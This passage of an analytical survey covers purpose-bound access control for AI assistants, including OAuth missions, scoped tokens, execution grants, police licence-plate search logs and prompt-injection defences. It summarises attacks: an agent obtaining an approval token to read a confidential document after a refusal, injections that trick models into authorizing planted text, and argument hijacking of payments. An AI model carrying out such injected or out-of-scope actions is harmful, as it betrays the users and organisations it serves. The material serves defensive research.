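The controller's model receives the request, the policies and descriptions of the data, but never the data itself. This protects the records from the reviewer. The model decides before anyone uses the dataset, so its inputs don't include the prompt that a requester writes afterwards.

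*Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the model less authority and consults it twice. An employee asks a chat agent a business question, such as who the company's top customers are. The agent searches a catalogue of the company's datasets, picks one, derives a purpose from the question and files an access request. A second model, called Governance AI, compares that purpose with company policy and with the dataset's contract, which sets out the terms of use. It writes warnings, for instance about a possible breach of personal data rules. The dataset's owner then reads the request and the warnings and decides whether to grant access.

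Owners may set rules that approve some requests automatically, such as those within a team or for non-critical data. In one of the paper's scenarios, an employee asks for the main reasons behind support tickets and gets access immediately, without human review. An owner who reviews a request herself has knowledge that the model lacks. She may know that the requester's team has no project like the one described, or she can call and ask.

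The second consultation comes just before a query runs. The server confirms that the user still has access, and Governance AI compares the query and its purpose with the contract and with the purpose for which the owner granted access. This reviewer therefore receives part of the later request. In the demonstration, a user who already has access to customer data asks for a file of top customers for a luxury email campaign, and the system blocks the query because the contract does not allow that use.

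That user, however, mentioned the campaign. Someone who asked only for the top customers, the question the owner had approved, could have received the same list and then used it for the campaign. Neither the owner nor the model would have had reason to refuse the request. The scenario shows that the system can stop a person who is open about a forbidden use, but not whether it can stop one who hides it. Tonnarelli and colleagues evaluated the system by surveying 16 people after a demonstration, so they have no figures for how often the check wrongly blocks or allows a query. One concern respondents raised was that a language model should not make security decisions.

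### Comparing behaviour with purpose afterwards

After access, the declared purpose can be compared with what the requester did. Tschantz and colleagues offer a theory for this comparison, which holds that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose.

To make this exact they use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability P(q′ | q, a) that action a in state q leads to state q′, and a reward r(q, a) for how well that action serves the purpose. A plan σ names one action for every state. Its value from state q is

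V(q) = r(q, a) + γ Σ P(q′ | q, a) V(q′), with a = σ(q)

where the sum runs over all possible next states and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Someone who pursues only purpose p would follow a plan with the highest value. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude plans with superfluous steps, even when those steps cost nothing.

Let B(p) be all the behaviour that the remaining plans could produce, and let L be all the behaviour that is consistent with the log. For a rule that someone may act only for p, the auditor's test is whether

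L ∩ B(p) = ∅

If the two sets have nothing in common, nobody planning for p would have acted this way, so the auditor has found a violation. If they overlap, the auditor cannot tell whether a violation occurred.

The example of the physician with the private practice shows both outcomes. He takes an X-ray, which is clear with probability 0.9 and lets him diagnose at once. If it is unclear, he has to send it to his practice, whose test succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis earns a reward of 12.

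Suppose the X-ray is clear and he sends it anyway, which delays the diagnosis by one step. If γ is 0.9, diagnosing at once is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and sending first is worth 0.81 × 12 = 9.72. No best plan for treatment includes sending a clear X-ray, so the auditor has proof that he broke the rule.

If the X-ray is unclear, sending it is the best plan for treatment, so the auditor finds no violation. But a physician who wanted the fee would also have sent it. Tschantz and colleagues say he has "tenable deniability" and consider it practically impossible to prove that someone complied. They take some consolation that such a person is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons.

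A step passes the test if it was not redundant in the plan, which is a weaker requirement than being necessary. If two specialists could each have made the diagnosis, sending the record to the first was not necessary, but it was still for treatment because this particular plan would have failed without it. A step can also be for a purpose that nobody achieves, as when the practice's medical test finds nothing.

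In the clinic example, the theory implies that reading the neighbour's diagnosis was not for reminders, because the reminder would have gone out no later without it. The auditor cannot use the same test to catch the clerk who copies forty telephone numbers for her friend in insurance, because an honest clerk would have read the same forty. Catching her would require a wider log. If the clinic also recorded that she pasted the numbers into a private email, the auditor could see that this step has no place in any plan for sending reminders.

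The same test works in reverse for prohibitions. If staff must not use records for marketing, and the log overlaps with nothing a marketer would do, the auditor knows they complied. An overlap does not by itself prove a violation, so Tschantz and colleagues advise auditors to concentrate on behaviour that fits the forbidden purpose and no permitted one.

They acknowledge the method's weaknesses. Somebody has to build the model and quantify how well each action serves a purpose. People also plan badly, so an auditor may flag an honest employee who pursued the permitted purpose inefficiently. If the rule instead prohibits a purpose such as marketing, the auditor may miss someone who markets incompetently, because their actions don't look like competent marketing.

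A purpose is harder to check when someone has mixed motives. Suppose a traveller from Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. He would rather drive, but he has time for both only if he flies to both. The lecture's organisers could object to paying for the Washington flight because he would have driven there had it not been for the meeting, and his employer could object because that flight does nothing to get him to New York. It doesn't help to say that a flight is for every purpose he would not have taken it without, because both flights would then be for both events, and the lecture's organisers would owe him the fare to New York. Tschantz and colleagues leave the problem unsolved.

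An AI assistant adds a complication that did not arise in the 2011 paper, because the model chooses many of the steps. If the assistant reads a diagnosis that it does not need for reminders, the cause may be the model's poor planning rather than the clerk's curiosity. To tell which, an auditor will need the clerk's free text as well as the list of reads.

### What police officers enter as a reason

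American police databases hold a large record of what people write when they have to give a reason. The private company Flock Safety runs a network of cameras that photograph passing cars and read their licence plates. Officers can search the results to see where a car has been, often through cameras far outside their own area. They don't need a warrant, but they must enter a reason for the search.

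Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff’s Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025) analysed searches by one Wisconsin sheriff's department between January 2024 and July 2025. The only reason entered for more than 6,700 of them was "investigation", or a misspelling or abbreviation of it. For another 806 it was the letter "f". The log had a column for case numbers, but it was blank in the copy the reporters received, so they could not match searches to cases. The department's spokesperson said it did not use the system for general surveillance or traffic enforcement. The reporters found 43 searches logged as "surveillance" and 30 as "traffic offense".

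The pattern is national. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told Wisconsin Examiner that of 11.4 million searches over six months, about 1.65 million (14.5%) had only the word "investigation" as a reason, and 22,743 had only dots. International Business Times' *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'* reports that later EFF work found "TBD" in more than 6,300 searches by over 30 agencies. One Indiana officer gave "LMAO" as the reason for searching more than 19,000 cameras. The system accepted all of these reasons, so it was checking little more than whether the field was empty.

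Flock has also tried to check the content of the stated reason. In June 2025 it introduced a filter to block searches for impermissible reasons, such as abortion-related searches in states that prohibit sharing such data, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quoted in Slashdot's *Flock's 'Creepy Cameras' Remain Major Threat to Privacy Despite Small Recent Changes*. Officers found that "investigation" or even "hehehe" would get through. Flock then replaced the text box with a menu of offence types. *Disproportionate by Default*, from Have I Been Flocked, a site critical of the company, dates this change to January 2026. EFF objected that the menu makes improper searches look uniform, and that nothing requires the chosen entry to match the true purpose.

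A Florida case shows how a plausible stated reason can hide misuse. FOX 13 News' *Flock adds new guardrails* reports that investigators accused a Haines City police officer of searching for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026. He allegedly gave reasons such as "Criminal Motor Vehicle Offense" and "Drugs/Narcotics", although she was not under criminal investigation. Both are normal grounds for a police search, so either would pass a check on form and probably a language model's review.

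EFF also looked at doubtful searches for which officers had openly stated their reasons. Police for the school system in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to verify that pupils lived in the district, over half of all their searches. Twenty-six agencies had used the network for noise complaints. These officers declared their purposes accurately, but the system had no rule against those purposes, and an accurate declaration helps only if someone has decided which purposes to refuse.

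A log entry can also make a legitimate search look improper. When EFF asked a North Carolina department about a search logged as "Employment Background", the chief called it a poor choice of words and said the investigator had been following up a possible breach of a protective order.

### Deterrence and liability

Someone who defends stated reasons could accept all of this and reply that the field is meant to make a liar put her name to a story that others can later disprove, not to block her request. The police record gives this reply some support.

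Reporters who searched local audit records found thousands of entries such as "ICE" and "immigration", according to the ACLU. EFF found that more than 80 agencies had entered derogatory or stereotyping terms for Romani people, often without naming any crime. A Waukesha police officer who had entered only a full stop as the reason for nearly 400 searches received extra training after Wisconsin Examiner asked about him. In the Haines City case, the stated reasons became part of the evidence because investigators could compare "Drugs/Narcotics" with the absence of any drugs case. An entry such as "investigation" would have been much less useful to them. The menu that EFF criticises may therefore have one advantage over free text, because a specific lie is easier to disprove if anyone checks it.

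Often nobody checks a declared purpose, or nobody does for a long time. The alleged searches in Haines City went on for 21 months. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that campaigns on civil liberties, lists a Florida deputy arrested for allegedly making 300 searches for a woman he wanted to date. Local reporters had noticed the pattern in the audit data before his department acted. Repeated searches for one plate usually give such officers away, and these would be visible even if the log had no reason field. Penalties can be light. TechRadar's *‘I don’t remember the case number leave me alone’* reports that departments "counseled" officers over bogus reasons, and that one department missed the 90-day deadline for referring an officer to an internal investigation.

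No one knows how much misuse the reason field prevents. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) lists more than 100 incidents involving licence-plate readers, including wrongful stops as well as stalking. Such a count includes only cases that came to light, so it misses any officer who decided against looking up a former girlfriend because he would have had to enter a reason. The exposures may also have taught some officers to reveal less in the reasons they enter, for example by writing "investigation" after reading about colleagues who were caught after entering "immigration".

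Flock's newest rules rely less on the officer's word. FOX 13 News reports that the company now requires every police customer to use a tool that flags unusual patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate or off-duty searches, and that flagged users are locked out during review. By the end of 2026, each search must also carry a case code that ties it to a criminal investigation. Officers can bypass this in an emergency, but the system will flag the search. Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, doubts that making an ineffective voluntary measure mandatory will improve it. His doubt is fair if the system accepts any code in the right format, or if an officer can enter the number of an unrelated case. A code is better evidence than a typed reason only if someone compares the plate with the case file. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) goes further and calls a warrant the minimum for searches of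 past locations, which would require a judge to review the evidence before the search.

Software can check the clinic's purpose much more easily than a police investigation, because every reminder should correspond to an appointment. A program can compare each night's reads with the calendar and report any that have no match.

The clinic is also liable. Van Binsbergen and colleagues explain that Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it processed data lawfully and for the purposes it specified. If it reuses data for a new purpose, it must assess whether that purpose is compatible with the original one, considering the link between the two, the context of collection, the type of data, the consequences for the people concerned and the safeguards. A log of one-word reasons would be poor evidence that the clinic had met these requirements.

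This kind of accountability is the main protection left against the clerk who copies forty telephone numbers. If several patients complain that an insurance salesman has called them, the clinic can look for a grant that covered them all, find the afternoon she ran the reminders, and confront her with the purpose she declared. This works only if the patients complain and the log records her name beside each read.

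## How a grant can be used for a different task

Suppose the clerk truthfully declares "appointment reminders" and the clinic's system issues a grant. The database later receives that grant with a query. Whether the clerk or the model can use the grant for another task depends on what it records and how much of that record the database compares with the query.

### What a token proves

On the web, a grant is commonly an OAuth access token, typically a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. A service can check that a trusted server issued the token and which account and scopes it covers, but not which task the user had in mind.

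Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, describe the gap in terms of operators and operands. The operator is the tool, such as "transfer", and the operands are its arguments, such as $100 and Bob. A scope covers only the operator. A user who wants an assistant to send Bob $100 has to grant it permission to make transfers, and the bank cannot tell from that permission whether the user wanted to send $100 to Bob or $5,000 to a stranger.

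Narrower scopes, such as "transfer up to 500", are of limited help. Amounts, recipients and dates combine in too many ways to list in advance, and some values, such as "a quarter of my balance", do not exist when the user gives permission. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for permission with exact values, but the program must know those values when it asks. A task with many steps then needs many approvals, and Sharma and colleagues expect users to respond by switching on automatic approval.

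Tokens can also outlast the task. McGuinness (2026) points out in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* that every token can be valid and every request within its scope while nothing checks whether the agent is still pursuing the task the user approved. If the clinic issued a week-long token to read patient records for Monday's reminders, the token would still open those records on Thursday, after the reminders had gone out.

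### Six things to compare

A service that wants to know whether a token fits a request needs more context. Shi and Mou (2026), in *When Approval Becomes Execution*, write this context as

C = (u, p, r, a, d, q)

Here C is the context of one request, not the set of operations that a credential permits, and p is the approver, not the purpose. For the clinic's reminders, the fields might be:

| Field | Meaning | Value for the reminders |
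|---|---|---|
| u | requester | the clerk's account |
| p | approver | the practice manager |
| r | resource | 3 fields for 40 patients |
| a | action | read |
| d | destination | the 40 patients |
| q | business purpose | appointment reminders |

Each field that the service ignores allows a different misuse. If it ignores r, a token for tomorrow's patients also opens the neighbour's record. If it ignores a, permission to read also allows a bulk export, and if it ignores d, the clerk can send the results to her friend in insurance. If it ignores u, a colleague can use the clerk's token, and if it ignores p, someone with no authority over the records can approve access to them. Checking q stops a token for reminders from being used for a request labelled "marketing", but it can't show whether either label is true.

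Shi and Mou study how these attributes get lost when an agent carries a token from one service to another. Established access-control models already use the attributes, and Shi and Mou do not claim to have invented a new model.

### A genuine token and the wrong document

They studied this in a competition where contestants attack AI agents inside a simulated company. A contestant writes the agent's task and can add a file of supporting instructions, but cannot alter the model, the company's services or the logs. The attacker is therefore a hostile requester, rather than an outsider who plants text for the agent to find. The company has a document service that guards confidential files and an approval service that issues tokens.

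Shi and Mou targeted three operations: exporting the chief executive's top-secret document, reading it, and reading a confidential workforce plan. In the successful runs, the agent first asked for the document, and the document service refused, indicating that the request lacked an authorization field. The agent then named an approver in a request to the approval service and received a token. It repeated its original request with the token in the missing field, and the document service carried out the operation.

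The token was genuine, and it listed an approver and a broad type of resource. But the logs contain no record of a check that this approver had authority over this document, or that the token covered this requester, action, destination and purpose. A service that made those checks would have refused the request whether or not the agent went along with the attack, so the failure lies mainly with the service.

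In nine runs of the original configuration, the document service accepted the token every time and the agent completed the target operation in eight. In the other run, the agent used the token to read the document but then retrieved its access log instead of exporting it. Shi and Mou also tried four variants, each with one component of the attack removed, and all 12 runs succeeded. Two tests on tasks without documents did not show the pattern. The attack seems to have depended less on any single component than on the document service, which pointed the agent towards a token when it refused the request and then accepted the token the agent presented.

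The 23 runs used one benchmark with three targets, so they show that the fault can occur, but not how common it is in real companies. Shi and Mou recommend binding each token to all six fields and an expiry time, but they did not test this or any other defence.

Binding the fields might not have been enough in this case. The agent obtained its token by requesting one and naming an approver. If the approval service had simply copied all six fields from that request, the token would have matched the request and the document service would still have released the file. A remedy therefore has to establish who decides the values of the token's fields, as well as which fields the token must include.

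### Binding tokens to an approved task

McGuinness proposes adding a record of the approved task to OAuth. The proposal is an individual draft from July 2026, not an adopted standard. It calls the record a Mission, and the process has five steps:

1. The agent's software submits a description of the task. This includes a goal in plain words, the resources it needs and an expiry time, and it may also propose exact permissions.
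2. The authorization server treats this description as untrusted and derives a list of permissions from it under the server's own policy.
3. An approver sees that list and consents to the permissions themselves, not just to the goal.
4. The server stores the task and the permissions, with a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that lets an auditor detect later changes.
5. Each token that the agent obtains for the task carries some or all of the permissions and a reference to the Mission. The server issues no more tokens once the Mission expires or someone revokes it.

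In the draft's example, an agent has to reconcile a quarter's invoices and post adjustments under $500. The server derives one permission to read invoices issued between 1 July and 30 September, and another to write journal entries of up to $500. A later token may narrow these permissions but never widen them. A new permission A counts as narrower than, or equal to, an approved permission B if

resources(A) ⊆ resources(B) and actions(A) ⊆ actions(B)

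and if every limit in B also appears in A, at least as tightly. A token for entries of up to $200 passes this test. A token for entries of up to $600 fails, and so does one that gives no ceiling at all, because the rule treats a missing limit as the loosest possible one.

The task description may also state a purpose, but McGuinness forbids the server to use that field to grant, widen or withhold permissions, so an injected instruction can't use the text to change them. Someone therefore has to translate the purpose into records and fields beforehand. The clinic's database would enforce the limits of 3 fields and 40 patients, but not the stated purpose of "reminders".

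The draft covers how tokens are issued and leaves checks on individual actions to a separate layer. A service that supports only ordinary OAuth scopes will enforce the broad scope and ignore the finer limits. Revoking a Mission also leaves existing tokens usable until they expire, unless the service checks their status with the authorization server, so McGuinness recommends short token lifetimes. The permissions also cannot express a rule such as "may read secrets and may write documents, but may not write secrets into documents".

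### Working out the expected call

Sharma and colleagues have each service independently determine which calls the user's task implies. In their main example, a user tells an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account.

The user signs the text of the task so that the agent cannot alter it, and both banks receive a copy. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program, written in a restricted language. Ordinary software then extracts the part of the program that determines Chase's own call, which the paper calls a natural-language slice. Simplified, the slice is

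transfer(me, Citi, b/4), if b > 1000, where b = Citi.getBalance(me)

Chase does not trust the agent to report b honestly, so Citi returns the balance in a signed envelope that records the value, say $1,200, and the call that produced it. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is more than $1,000, and divides the balance by four to get $300. It then allows a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user for permission.

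The system addresses the gap between operators and operands, including operands that nobody knew when the task began. The evaluation covered 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount or recipient, using a tool the task did not need, or skipping a condition. All 100 tasks went through without interrupting the user when their text stated every value, compared with 71 under the original wording. The other 29 left something unspecified, such as a detail that the agent had to find in a file, so the system asked the user about it.

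The system detected all 634 departures under both wordings and asked the user for permission each time, which Sharma and colleagues count as blocking. They constructed the bad calls directly. They did not test whether a requester could write a task whose translation permitted too much, because they treated the user as trusted and the agent as untrusted.

### Certificates that only narrow

Zhu and Wang derive a short-lived certificate from a user's message. It is less exact than a slice, but it has a fixed upper limit. It lists the kinds of action the request justifies, such as reading or exporting, along with the records and date ranges involved, the largest permissible effect and an expiry time. The gateway first uses the certificate to hide tools the request does not require, and then to check the arguments of each call the model proposes.

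The gateway needs to both hide tools and check arguments. In a small test with 12 invented tasks, 7 of them attacks or ambiguous requests, hiding tools alone still let 2 of the 7 end in an unsafe action, because a visible tool could accept arguments that exceeded what the task allowed. When the gateway also checked the arguments, none of the 7 ended in an unsafe action.

Even a badly wrong certificate cannot widen the static policy. But the certificate guarantees that the agent stays within the user's request only if it represents that request accurately and the tools do no more than their descriptions claim.

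Zhu and Wang measured how far practice fell short of the second guarantee. In end-to-end runs with real models, no unsafe action went through. But in 9% to 27% of the attack and mismatch tasks, depending on the run, the system accepted a draft of an action that the request did not justify. A draft does no harm while it waits for review, but a busy reviewer may approve it. When the researchers later applied stricter rules to the recorded runs, the rules removed these drafts but also substantially reduced the useful work done.

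### A grant for one exact action

A grant can be even narrower. In *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who work at a security company, specify a grant that covers a single action with every parameter filled in. For a disclosure, the parameters would include the data and its destination.

The system first fixes the proposed action so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. It then compares the action with a root policy, an operational policy and a trusted record of what the user intends. The operational policy can add to the root policy's requirements but cannot weaken them. Either policy may require evidence, and the system does not proceed if that evidence is missing, expired or conflicting. If the action passes these checks, the system can issue a grant, which it checks again against current conditions when the agent presents it. The agent can use each grant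 successfully only once.

At the clinic, one grant could limit reading to the 3 fields and 40 patients, and another could limit sending to one message with an exact text and telephone number. The clerk could not use the first to read her neighbour's record or the second to message a different number. If the document service in Shi and Mou's study had required such a grant, it would not have accepted a token for broad document access.

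So far, Wu and colleagues have built and tested the design only for money transfers. All 34 fixed test cases and 15 checks on changes and expiry gave the specified results. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded. The tests show that software can follow this part of the specification, but not that the record of the user's intention is correct, which the design assumes.

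### Replaying the same request under different tokens

All these designs rely on the idea that a narrow scope, enforced outside the model, will limit the damage when the model makes a bad request. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested this directly. Experiments on defences often run the agent afresh under each one. If the agent deletes a file in one run and only reads it in another, the difference may come from the model's varying behaviour rather than the defence. Hagverdiyev instead recorded one request from the model, with its action, resource and arguments, and submitted that same request under four conditions, resetting the simulated service each time:

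- The broad bearer token carried a valid signature and a task identifier, but no limit on actions or resources.
- The scoped token listed the permitted actions and resources.
- The sender-bound token had the same list and also required proof that whoever presented it held a particular private key.
- In the last condition, an external policy engine called Open Policy Agent made the decision, using the same list.

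The experiment used 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each, the agent read text containing an instruction planted by an outsider. Five small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) attempted each scenario ten times.

| Model | Usable decisions | Requests outside the task | Carried out with the broad token | Carried out with any scoped condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
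| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

The percentages are shares of usable decisions. The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and the service carried out 1,649 of them under the broad token. The other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to scope, and the replay design does not credit those failures to the scoped tokens. The scoped conditions did not refuse any request that the task permitted.

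The private key and the policy engine added no measured benefit because the list of actions and resources had already stopped every harmful request. The key protects against a thief who copies a token, but in these scenarios the agent presented its own token. In separate tests, the service correctly rejected stolen tokens and reused proofs. The policy engine applied the same rule as the list, in a different place. Neither would hinder the clinic's clerk, since her own software holds the key and would sign a misdirected query just as it would a legitimate one.

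Hagverdiyev notes that a correctly enforced scope should produce zeros. The figures for the broad token are more informative because they show how much a service will carry out when it checks only that a token is valid. A smaller trial on six tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, had similar results. The benchmark recorded a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with scoped ones, but the model was weak and completed the user's task in only 5 of the broad runs and 6 of the scoped ones.

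A fixed list of actions and resources also fails to prevent some misuse. In an earlier pilot, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and the scoped token allowed both payments because the list did not include the number of payments the user wanted. The single-use grants that Wu and colleagues describe are meant to prevent this.

The attackers in this experiment were outsiders, and the researcher wrote the scope for each task. The service's check does not depend on who persuaded the model to make a request, so a scope fixed in advance should block out-of-scope calls prompted by a hostile requester just as well. The experiment does not show that this protection holds if the requester can influence the scope.

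### When the requester shapes the scope

Several remedies derive the scope from the user's request, often with a language model. This seems circular. If the clerk asks for reminders that mention each patient's condition, an accurate translation of her request into a scope will include the diagnosis field, and every later check will pass. A better translator would not help, because the translation is already accurate.

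To see which remedies escape this objection, let S(f) be the scope that a system derives from the requester's free text f. Let L(s) be a limit that the organisation sets in advance and looks up from the structured request s. If the system permits only operations that fall within both, the permitted set is

A = S(f) ∩ L(s)

and A ⊆ L(s) whatever the requester writes. Manipulating f can get her everything in L(s) but nothing beyond it. Without L, the permitted set is simply S(f), and she is writing her own permissions. She still declares the purpose in s, so a false declaration may select a wider L, but changing the wording of her prompt will not.

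The slices that Sharma and colleagues describe have no such limit of their own. They are a strong defence against an agent that strays from the user's task, but if the user is hostile, the task itself is the problem. When a call departs from the task, the system asks the user for permission, which at the clinic would mean asking the clerk. The clinic would need general limits, such as a spending cap, which Sharma and colleagues regard as a separate layer that can run alongside their system.

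In Zhu and Wang's certificates, the static policy serves as the limit L. That policy restrains the clerk only if the clinic ties it to the reminder purpose rather than to the service account.

The objection still applies to an OAuth Mission if the server derives permissions from free text with a model's help. The draft allows this, but McGuinness recommends explicit mappings to resources and actions instead. The purpose field cannot affect permissions under the draft, so the clinic would have to attach its mapping to something else. For instance, it could register the reminder program as a separate client that can never receive more than the 3 fields.

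The draft allows a user to approve her own Mission, and self-approval would not stop the clerk. If the practice manager has to approve it instead, the manager sees the derived permissions displayed separately from the clerk's description and can ask why a reminder needs a diagnosis, but only for as long as the manager reads the list.

Wu and colleagues' execution grants can be exact and still allow misuse, since a grant can precisely name the neighbour's diagnosis. If the clinic writes the root policy, the protection comes from that policy and the evidence it requires. The clinic could require proof from the appointment calendar that each patient is due tomorrow, which no wording of the prompt can supply.

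The objection does not apply to the fixed scopes in Hagverdiyev's experiment, because the requester had no part in writing them. The clinic can likewise write one list for reminders and reuse it every day. Scopes derived from the request are still worth adding to that list, because they can narrow access further when the requester is honest and the danger comes from an outsider or a model's mistake.

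Open-ended tasks are harder because nobody can list the necessary records in advance. To investigate a patient's complaint, for example, the clerk may need letters, bookings and notes. For such tasks, McGuinness suggests limits that apply to every record the agent might access, such as a single customer, a date range or a maximum amount. The clinic could allow read-only access to the complaining patient's file for one week. The clerk could still look at more of that file than the complaint required, but she could not open her neighbour's file.

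## How parameters become instructions, and what fixed templates prevent

After the clinic's system issues a grant for appointment reminders, the application assembles the model input. This gives the clerk another opportunity to manipulate the request, because the application puts some of the values she supplies in the same text as the developer's instructions.

### From separate fields to one text

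Developers usually write the model input as a template, a fixed text with slots for the values that change. The clinic's template starts with the developer's instructions, followed by typed slots for the date, the language and the kind of message, then a free-text slot for the clerk's note, and finally the retrieved records.

Software fills the slots and passes the result to the model as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words, not access tokens). Nothing in the sequence enforces the slots' types or authors. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) traces prompt injection to this design. A model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each token influences the others, does not distinguish instructions from untrusted data.

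A value can therefore act as an instruction whenever the model interprets it as one. Suppose the clerk uses the note to request the reason for each visit instead of to mention parking. The developer meant the slot for message content, but the model receives the clerk's request in plain English alongside the developer's own and may comply. An "output format" slot has the same weakness if it accepts free text, since describing a table with a diagnosis column also requests diagnoses. A name can carry an instruction too, because patients type their own names on the intake form. That attack would come from an outsider, whereas the clerk supplies the note and the format.

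Some developers tag the parts of a prompt to keep them separate. In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose a managed template that puts user commands, tool responses and the application's policies inside separate tags. The tags are also text, and they help only if the model follows them. In *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) attacked FATH, an earlier defence in which the model sorts content into authorized and unauthorized tagged regions. They worded the injected text so that the model would copy it into the authorized region even after identifying it as an injection. The stronger of their two attacks succeeded against GPT-5-Chat 54% of the time on a question-answering task. They did not test A2AS, but it also relies on the model's own reasoning to interpret boundaries.

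### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

The fault resembles SQL injection, a long-known attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a quotation mark to end the intended value and then add a command in SQL.

The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The program first gives the database a query with a placeholder, such as "find the appointment for patient ?". The database parses this query, which fixes the command, and then treats the visitor's entry only as a value. If the entry contains SQL, the database compares it with patients' names like any other string and finds no match.

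This works because SQL's grammar separates commands from values. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes this boundary as deterministic, whereas the boundary between instruction and data in a prompt depends on context and is ultimately undefined. A language model has no parsing step that prevents a value from becoming a command. David C warns developers not to treat a model's response as if such a boundary existed, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's experts think prompt injection may never be fully eliminated and advise limiting its impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

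The comparison also fails for a reason specific to hostile requesters. A website's visitors have no legitimate reason to write SQL, so the database can safely treat everything they type as data. The clerk's note, however, is supposed to influence what the model writes, and "Mention the parking" is a legitimate instruction. Even with a perfect method of separating instructions from data, the clinic would still have to decide which instructions she may give.

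### What each kind of parameter can change

Some slots give the clerk much more control than others.

| Kind of parameter | Example | What the clerk can change | Check before assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | English or Spanish | which of the clinic's options applies | the value is on the list |
| Number | days ahead | how much the request covers | the value is within a range |
| Identifier | patient number | whose record the application reads | the patient is due tomorrow |
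| Format option | text message or letter | the layout and any fields that come with it | the clinic has approved the layout and its fields |
| Free text | note to add | anything the model can be persuaded to do | no complete check exists |

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains that an integer or a true-or-false value cannot represent an instruction, because an instruction requires free-form text. But a number can still widen a request, for example by extending a date range, so the clinic needs to limit the number's size as well as its type. Identifiers need a similar limit because they select records.

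Format options are easy to misclassify. A menu offering "text message" and "letter" is a closed list, but a box labelled "output format" is free text. The clinic should classify each slot by what it accepts, whatever the developer expects people to enter.

### Closed templates

A closed template contains only slots that software can check completely. The clinic could close the reminder template by replacing the note box with a menu of additions, such as parking or arriving early, and writing the sentence for each one itself. The clerk could then no longer put her own words into the model input.

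This narrows the gap between what the decision point checks and what the model receives. The clerk's free text, f, drops out of the model input, which leaves only the structured request s and the retrieved data R:

x = assemble(s, R)

If s includes every slot value and the decision point checks them all, it has examined everything the clerk contributes directly. R may still include text that a patient typed, so outsiders can add unchecked text even though the clerk can't do so directly.

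A clinic that wants to keep the note box could have a second model read the notes. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* proposes a quarantined agent, which reads untrusted text, and a privileged agent, which chooses actions. The quarantined agent may pass the privileged agent values of approved types, such as integers and true-or-false answers, but never free text.

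To use this against the clerk, the clinic would have to treat her note as untrusted. The quarantined agent could read the note and report only whether it mentions parking, and software would then add the clinic's own sentence about parking. Even if the clerk completely controlled the quarantined agent, the most she could achieve through that answer would be an unnecessary line about parking. She also could not add useful information the clinic had not anticipated, such as a warning that the lift is broken.

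### Binding the arguments of a call

Argument binding restricts the model's proposed tool calls instead of its input. Before a call runs, software compares its arguments with values or limits that someone approved earlier. A misled model can still propose a harmful call, but the software refuses it if the arguments fall outside those values or limits.

Weng and colleagues built a system of this kind for office workflows. A member of staff prepares the steps in advance. Each step is a template that names a tool, fixes some of its arguments and limits others, for instance to an approved list. Software then chains the steps together, working backwards from the last:

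b_k = T_k ‖ 0 and b_i = T_i ‖ H(b_(i+1))

where k is the number of steps, T_i is the template for step i, ‖ joins two strings, and H produces a hash. Each step contains the hash of the next one, so changing any step alters every hash before it. The member of staff signs only the first hash and the number of steps.

During the run, software verifies the signature and releases one template at a time. The model proposes a call, and the software carries it out only if the tool and arguments satisfy the released template. Other text, including an injected instruction, may influence the proposal but cannot authorize it. The hash chain is needed as well as the signature, because in a separate test, a version that verified only the signature accepted reordered, altered and added steps.

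The system compares arguments in three ways:

- **Sequential binding** requires the same bytes in the same order. It suits a telephone number, in which a single changed digit matters.
- **Set binding** ignores order and repetition. It suits a list of patients whose records the model may read.
- **Multiset binding** ignores order but counts repetitions. If Ana has two appointments tomorrow and Ben has one, the messages should go to Ana, Ana and Ben in any order. Set binding would wrongly accept a list with Ana only once.

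Weng and colleagues tested the system on 85 cases of argument hijacking, in which an attacker changes the intended tool's arguments but not the tool itself. The agent first read text containing an injection, then had to make a payment or transfer with approved arguments. In one example, the user wanted to pay an $85 bill, and the injection contained an instruction to send $500 to a different payee.

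| Model | Hijacked without the system | Hijacked with it |
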